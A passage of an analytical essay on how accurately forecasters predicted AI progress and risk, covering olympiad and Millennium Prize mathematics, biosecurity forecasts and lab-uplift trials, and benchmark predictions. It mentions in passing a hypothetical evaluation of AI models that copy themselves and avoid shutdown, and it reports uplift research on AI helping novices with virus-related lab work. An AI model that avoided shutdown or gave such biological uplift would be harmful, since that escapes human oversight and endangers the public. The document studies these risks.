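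This comparison is stronger evidence than the correlation with overall accuracy because it uses individual questions and does not depend on their outcomes. It suggests that the most and least worried participants had similar expectations for the next few years but disagreed about what would happen much later. If so, an unexpected benchmark score would surprise both groups and give little reason to prefer one group's risk estimate to the other's.

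*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The paper's proposed explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. This bias could make worried people's estimates too high just as easily as unworried people's too low.

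### The gap between the two groups

As a group, the superforecasters gave lower estimates of both AI progress and AI risk than the experts did, which looks like a shared error. They may have been less worried because they underrated AI, but the pattern alone doesn't establish that.

But the two groups differed in much the same way on nuclear war, where AI progress is a much less plausible explanation. The nuclear experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. A difference in how fragile people think the world is could explain all of this, even if benchmark forecasts played no part. The two groups almost agreed, at about 0.004%, on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is better historical evidence, so the experts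 did not give higher numbers for everything.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's answers, can be a reason to side with the superforecasters. In both groups, participants who scored higher gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. If people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict events well, the low estimates deserve more weight.

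Hadshar gives a good reason for caution. Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters came out ahead only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may just know how their colleagues think. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

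### Looking for short-run questions that matter more

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The group looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

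Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants expected the best of these questions to close the gap between their forecasts by only about one percentage point. The participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in his view, understood each other's arguments well.

The sceptics said they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave this only about a 1% chance by 2030, so it hardly affected how much they *expected* to change their minds. A forecaster can therefore consider a surprising mathematics score almost irrelevant to extinction and still raise their estimate tenfold after a different surprise about AI.

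## Mathematics from olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

After AI systems had mastered the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, they reached gold-medal standard at the much harder International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Forecasters had made numerical predictions about both events.

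### The olympiad

In November 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for a disagreement about AI that would be resolved soon. They disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

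No money was at stake. Christiano proposed that if AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. If AI failed, that person should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano had given failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano later agreed that people could reasonably change their minds by less, since neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

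Both figures now look low, and some people thought so at the time. One reader of Christiano's post gave 30%. Another guessed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%, and Christiano admitted this made him uneasy about the bet. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were about as doubtful as Christiano, and the superforecasters were more doubtful.

Later forecasts were closer. In October 2024, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before March 2025. But that question counts only open-source systems, so it stayed open after closed systems reached gold, when the Metaculus estimate was August 2026. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on the bet, stood at 45% on 12 July 2025.

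OpenAI announced a week later that one of its experimental language models had reached the gold-medal standard. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement, in which a company researcher said that the model had followed the contestants' rules, with no tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's model and a Google model solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

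Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new capability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems. He rated the five solved problems 25 or less and the sixth, which neither model solved, 50, a rating he calls "brutal". Earlier AI systems had already solved problems harder than those five. One of Google's models had solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 from the 2024 olympiad. The 2025 olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models could solve harder problems than the earlier systems. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because each model had only one attempt and still produced five proofs without a logical gap.

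Christiano had expected medals to be a noisy measure, because some years' exams include several problems that suit machines, and AI had four years to get such an exam. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in at least one of those years, and it failed to in 2025. He had also written in advance that gold without the hardest problem would change his views in the same direction as gold with it, but by less.

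The original forecasts were still inaccurate. Epoch AI was comparing the July models with others from the previous year or so, while Christiano and Yudkowsky were forecasting from 2021. If models were already close to winning gold by early 2025, someone forecasting in 2021 would be just as surprised, and most of the unexpected progress came before the medal.

### LEAP and the two-year rule

By the time of the olympiad, the Forecasting Research Institute had started asking about harder problems. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to run until 2028. Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. About 1,400 members of the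 public also take part. LEAP can track how the same people's forecasts change, whereas the 2022 tournament collected one set of forecasts over a few months.

In 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Assistance would count if five specialists agreed that AI's part was original and important and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

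The experts' median was 20.4% for 2030, and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. For 2040 the experts' median was 60%, but a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

These numbers are lower than they would have been if LEAP had asked when someone would find a proof. Under LEAP's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A "yes" for 2027 therefore needed a published proof by the end of 2025, only months after LEAP asked the question. Someone who correctly foresaw a proof in September 2026 should still have answered close to zero for 2027.

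Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, told Reynolds that he had noticed the rule and given a 2% chance for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's forecasts. He was most influenced by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Hassabis was about right on the date, although another company solved one first. Mayland thought that other panellists might have missed the remark, or that the Clay Institute's rules might have lowered their forecasts.

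To see how much the rules could matter for 2030, imagine a forecaster who thought there was a 50% chance that someone would publish an AI-assisted proof by the end of 2028. If they also thought there was a 40% chance that the Clay Institute would then accept it by 2030, they should have answered

$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%,$$

almost exactly the panel's median. The institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. If it took as long over a proof from 2026, the answer for 2030 would be "no", and the low forecasts would count as good ones.

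The rules are a much weaker excuse for the 2040 forecasts, since even a seven-year wait leaves plenty of time. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not make an accepted contribution within fifteen years, and AI systems produced the mathematics in about one year.

### Two proofs in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that seemed to challenge AI's promise on this problem and to favour a more human approach.

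Three months later, on 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved the problem. The system proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, one of the versions that the Clay Institute accepts as a solution. OpenAI had begun work only on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. A group of about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that use tools and exchange messages) had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. Forecasters who revise their numbers every few months cannot keep up with work that takes less than a week.

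Three days later, the Clay Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its process for evaluating solutions "deliberately unhurried".

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed the next day that it was correct.

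Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Mathematicians don't yet know whether the proof contains new concepts or combines a vast number of known ones. Alpöge chose the general approach, and said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

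### What people expected just before

In November 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059, according to a list beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached about 2035 just before the proof. The date moved more than twenty years in twelve months, always in the same direction. Forecasters who use all their information shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they were reacting late.

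But much of the lag may come from forecasters who had stopped paying attention, because Metaculus continues to count old predictions. Mowshowitz thinks an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, though not nearly as early as 2026. The November 2025 date came from only 21 people. On a related Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median was July 2036 in July 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026. It moved only seven months earlier, even though AI had won olympiad gold and settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in the meantime, and the number of forecasters rose only from 16 to 17. Another Metaculus forecast, from 12 people, gave 2081 as the year somebody would solve Navier–Stokes in the way OpenAI did.

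Questions that attracted more forecasters produced better forecasts. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance. On clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance that this would happen before July 2025, and no AI had solved one by then. Anyone who argues for systematic underprediction by citing 2059 and 2081 but not the 58% would be relying on the site's least active questions.

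Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, is harder to dismiss as out of date. Thirty-five days before the proof, and after OpenAI had announced the quasi-Riemann result, he thought the full hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050" for a proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that date as his guess for people and AI working together, not for AI alone.

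Yet Tao had judged Navier–Stokes very well. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI to solve some closely related problems about fluids. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* reports that Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their methods to Navier–Stokes and wouldn't have been surprised if AI helped someone do it. He could see a method that might work for Navier–Stokes but not for the Riemann hypothesis, where he was wrong by more than two decades.

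Superforecasters also underestimated progress. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. That is a much smaller error than "maybe 2050" might suggest, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Claude did far worse when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, answering 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz thinks its main mistake was failing to consider why someone was asking.

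A few people did pick 2026. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote that the hypothesis would fall on 21 November, the day the two groups confirmed the proof. The post was fiction, and in it Gödel's incompleteness theorem, an established result, also falls the following February. Many people post dates for many events, so one correct date is little evidence of skill. Schwartz's bet is better evidence because he risked money, but it is only one bet.

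### Was the proof a warning?

Soon after Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He thinks it is important that they named it in advance. Because they did, sceptics can't reply, as they could when AI solved other famous problems, that there are many such problems and AI solved the ones that happened to be easy for it.

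Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody could make a weapon from that uranium yet, but the same process might soon produce uranium that could be used in one.

People chose the Riemann hypothesis as an indicator in advance, so it wasn't cherry-picked, but it may still be a poor indicator. Understanding AI traces some of the problem's symbolic importance to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The danger in that story comes from how the AI pursues its goal. Alpöge and Claude's proof shows that AI can do the mathematics, but it is little evidence that AI would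 behave that way.

Understanding AI takes Yudkowsky's warning seriously but suggests that it "could also be totally wrong". The skill needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and a model that can solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had similarly argued that some narrow skills seem to require a great deal of general intelligence in people, but that machines have often acquired them without the rest of that intelligence. This was part of the commenter's reason for not being very pessimistic about AI. Another commenter pointed out that software can check proofs, so an AI system can practise mathematics without a human teacher.

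On the timing argument, though, Yudkowsky and Understanding AI disagree less than they seem to. AI research consists largely of mathematics and code, the fields where Understanding AI accepts that the skill applies. It also accepts that the proof may foreshadow faster AI progress in the coming months. It doubts whether the skill extends to everything else. This doubt matters most if causing a catastrophe would require abilities that are hard to test, such as deceiving people for months.

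The olympiad result gives some reason to think that AI's abilities extend beyond tasks that software can check. The 2025 models solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language, which software could not check automatically. Epoch AI saw this as relevant well beyond mathematics, to any work that is hard to verify but that people can recognise as good. However, those five problems were fairly easy by olympiad standards, and mathematicians agree much more closely on what makes a good proof than most people do on what makes a good plan.

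Mowshowitz makes much the same point about the proof that Carlsmith made about new AI systems: people who already expected it shouldn't change their views much. Suppose two people agree that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and 5% if it can't. Anna thinks a proof is 80% likely, and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. Before they know the outcome, their overall risk estimates should be

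$$\text{Anna: } 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 9\%$$

$$\text{Ben: } 0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 5.5\%.$$

When the proof appears, both should raise their estimates to 10%. That is an increase of one percentage point for Anna and 4.5 for Ben, because her estimate already reflected most of the bad news. If the year had ended without a proof, Anna would have had to lower her estimate by four points and Ben by only half a point.

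The example also shows what Yudkowsky and Understanding AI disagree about. If the proof is unrelated to the danger, the risk is the same with or without it, say 5%, and Ben should stay at 5% however astonished he is. His surprise should change his estimate only if he already believed that a world with such a proof is more dangerous than one without it.

In December 2024, Yudkowsky had given the same advice as Mowshowitz when he told his readers to imagine how they would feel if AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way already. By that standard, the proof should worry other people much more than it worries Mowshowitz, who reports only a "small lurch" at the news. The timing surprised him, but earlier results in mathematics had already changed his mind.

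Christiano went further than either of them by writing down in advance how a mathematical result would change his forecasts. He thought olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, a failure should have lowered that probability only slightly, to about 24%. He also thought gold might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to extremely powerful AI, from 30% to 50%, and that it would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow. He did not say how much gold would change his estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

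People can also overreact to a surprise. In the week of the Riemann proof, the implied chance on a real-money betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the new price an overreaction.

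## Biological risk: a test passed early and a laboratory trial

Christiano had left open how much a new AI capability would change the risk of catastrophe. In biology, one group of forecasters estimated both when AI would reach certain levels of skill and how much more likely a deadly epidemic would become once it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (the prevention of accidental and deliberate outbreaks) and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

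The institute then described thirteen capabilities that language models might have by early 2026, and asked how each would change the estimate. The median expert's estimate was 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

### A test passed more than five years early

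SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether someone can work out why an experiment has failed and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the test has 322 questions, and that about three dozen leading virologists averaged only 22% on the portions they took. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Guessing is therefore of little use, since even with four statements it succeeds only about one time in 16.

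The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3, an OpenAI model, and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast. AI had probably also reached a second capability from the list, which was giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

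If the experts stand by their own conditional estimate, they should now put the risk in 2028 at 1.5% instead of 0.3%, five times as high. They need only accept that something they expected in the 2030s has already happened, and can keep their views on viruses, terrorists and laboratories. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 14% instead of about 3%.

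The original 0.3% should already have included some allowance for early success. Let *p* be the probability an expert gave to AI matching the top team by early 2026, and *r* the risk if it didn't. Then

$$0.3\% = p \times 1.5\% + (1 - p)\,r.$$

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* can be at most 20%. If *p* was 10%, *r* was about 0.17%. Group medians need not obey this equation exactly, but an expert whose estimates were consistent could combine a low overall estimate with a conditional estimate of 1.5% only by thinking early success unlikely. The timing argument therefore follows almost directly from the arithmetic.

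Its weak point is the 1.5%, which nobody can check. The experts also gave a median estimate of 1.25% for a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That ability should be far more alarming than a good score on a troubleshooting test, yet the estimate was slightly lower. The experts apparently agreed that AI skill in biology would be dangerous but had no precise idea how dangerous each skill would be.

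In the influenza scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% on the assumption that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That removes about nine tenths of the increase above the baseline. The institute didn't ask how the same measures would affect the 1.5%, but a person who expects strong safeguards by 2028 has good reason to choose a lower number. Some protection has also arrived early. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons.

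### The Active Site trial

In their estimate, the experts also assumed that a model that answers virology questions well would help someone do laboratory work. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. A test of the model alone can't measure uplift, because nobody is using the model and there is no comparison group.

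In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research group, measured how much AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks. Three "core" tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus that participants produced was a safe one that can't reproduce by itself. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the scientists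 who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

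The trial is good evidence against AI having had a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions. Hong and colleagues give the rates they had assumed when planning the trial.

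| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasts were too high. The overall median implied that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would succeed, five times as many as did. The superforecasters were closest, though their forecast for the AI group was still three times too high. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between the superforecasters' and the virologists'. With groups this small, their differences are not statistically significant, but the ranking held in more than three quarters of the resamples Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

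The virologists erred mostly by greatly overestimating how many novices would succeed even without AI. Their two medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis puts the effect on the three core tasks at 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, so the virologists may have been about right on AI's relative effect.

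In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did, which made them less accurate on AI benchmarks and more accurate on climate technology. Their low expectations helped them again in this trial. A forecaster who expects little from any new technology will do badly at predicting what AI can answer and well at predicting what a beginner can do with it after eight weeks, so neither result shows much about how well that forecaster understands AI.

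### How the result changed risk estimates

The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Before they saw the results, their median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more.

That median is surprising given the earlier study, whose experts had said that a very similar risk would rise to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI had already passed it months before. The two groups had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But judging by its median, the second group seems either not to have heard about the test result or to have thought it much less important than the first group did.

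Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's outcome. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although they write that most forecasters slightly lowered theirs. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This fits poorly with the shared-error argument. The forecasters expected too much of AI, and if that mistake affected their risk estimates at all, it probably made them too high. The most accurate forecasters did start with a lower median than the whole group, though the difference was small compared with the spread.

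Someone who accepted both groups' reactions would raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% because of the test, then lower it to 1% because of the trial. But this calculation probably gives the trial too little weight. The test score alarmed people mainly because they took it as a sign that AI could give practical help, and the trial measured that help directly.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, similarly thinks the trial suggests that the risk from AI in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. In a 2026 essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, he adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI does in the real world. Participants may have been slow to learn to use the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But Active Site supplied the laboratory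 and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

### Why good answers did not produce more successes

Part of the explanation is that a test gives credit for each question separately, while a laboratory procedure fails if any essential step fails. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will complete the procedure only about 11% of the time.

Another part is that beginners get less out of a model than it can give. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, while Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61%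 for the latest models alone. Those models were newer than the ones the novices used, so the comparison exaggerates how far the novices fell short of what their models could do.

Experts write the questions on such tests in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong." During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

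Biologists call this know-how tacit knowledge, and some commentators took the trial as evidence that the need for it protects the public from amateurs with chatbots. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge that reading. They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. The task begins with choosing materials, which can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

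So bad advice stopped many people before their manual skill mattered. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because the people who chose a workable plan were probably better at the practical work too. The distinction matters for forecasting because better models can correct bad advice within a year, whereas a shortage of manual skill might last much longer.

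Even manual skill may be a weaker barrier than it sounds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people can learn basic techniques in weeks, and that only expert judgment, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, takes years. They point to the thousands of school and university students who learn laboratory work every year. Most of those students have teachers, however. Active Site's participants had none, and eight weeks was not enough time for more than nine in ten of them.

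### Newer models

Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025. Righetti notes that AI companies released four new leading models during the trial, so its results were already somewhat out of date when it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 handle badly written questions better and no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. They think a new trial might well find more uplift.

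Other research from 2026 gives reasons for caution about how much AI can help novices. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI can design complete experiments of a common kind in molecular biology. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but its plans often contained an error that an experienced biologist would routinely catch. Letting a model try ten times produced more good plans, but only someone who can recognise a good plan would benefit, and novices found it difficult to recognise bad advice.

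Studies of planning disagree as well. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes research by Britain's AI Security Institute in which AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute also reported that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without a model, and the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. The studies used different models, tasks and standards of success, so their results can't be treated as one measure of planning uplift that has risen over time.

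The companies' assessments have become more worrying. In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. By mid-2026, the published laboratory trials had tested only novices, who have the most to learn but are the furthest from being able to do serious harm. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

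Even if a new trial found a large effect, it would be unclear what that meant for the risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a model in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist then rises sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a smaller proportional increase from a bigger effect on easier tasks. They said that if 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks in a repeat of the trial, against 5% without it, they would raise their median estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, they would raise it to 1.3%.

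After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The forecasters also disagreed less about the risk after seeing the result and one another's answers. They had predicted 27% for the 2025 models before learning the result, so they may now be overcorrecting. Their forecast of a rise of four percentage points in four years makes little allowance for a jump like the one AI made on the virology test.

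## Forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, forecasters could have read about the misses on MATH and MMLU. If a correctable habit had caused those misses, later forecasts should have been more accurate.

AI Digest asked people around that time to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through its monthly AI newsletter and the social network X. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

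These people chose to take part, and their views differed greatly from those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Their accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasters in general, but it helps show whether people who already expect fast and dangerous progress still underpredict it.

### Five benchmarks

About half the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

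| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, results averaged less than 7 points above the forecasts. In the first year of the 2021 contest, the MATH result was almost 38 points above its forecast.

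The overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. The median forecast was well below the final result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and somewhat above it among those who answered after.

Some respondents forecast Cybench scores that were too low because they thought the tasks looked hard and ignored how quickly scores had been rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. The second mistake fits poorly with the shared-error argument because the people who made it took the danger seriously, and that was part of why they forecast low scores.

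OSWorld is harder to interpret. Its designers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from rather different tests.

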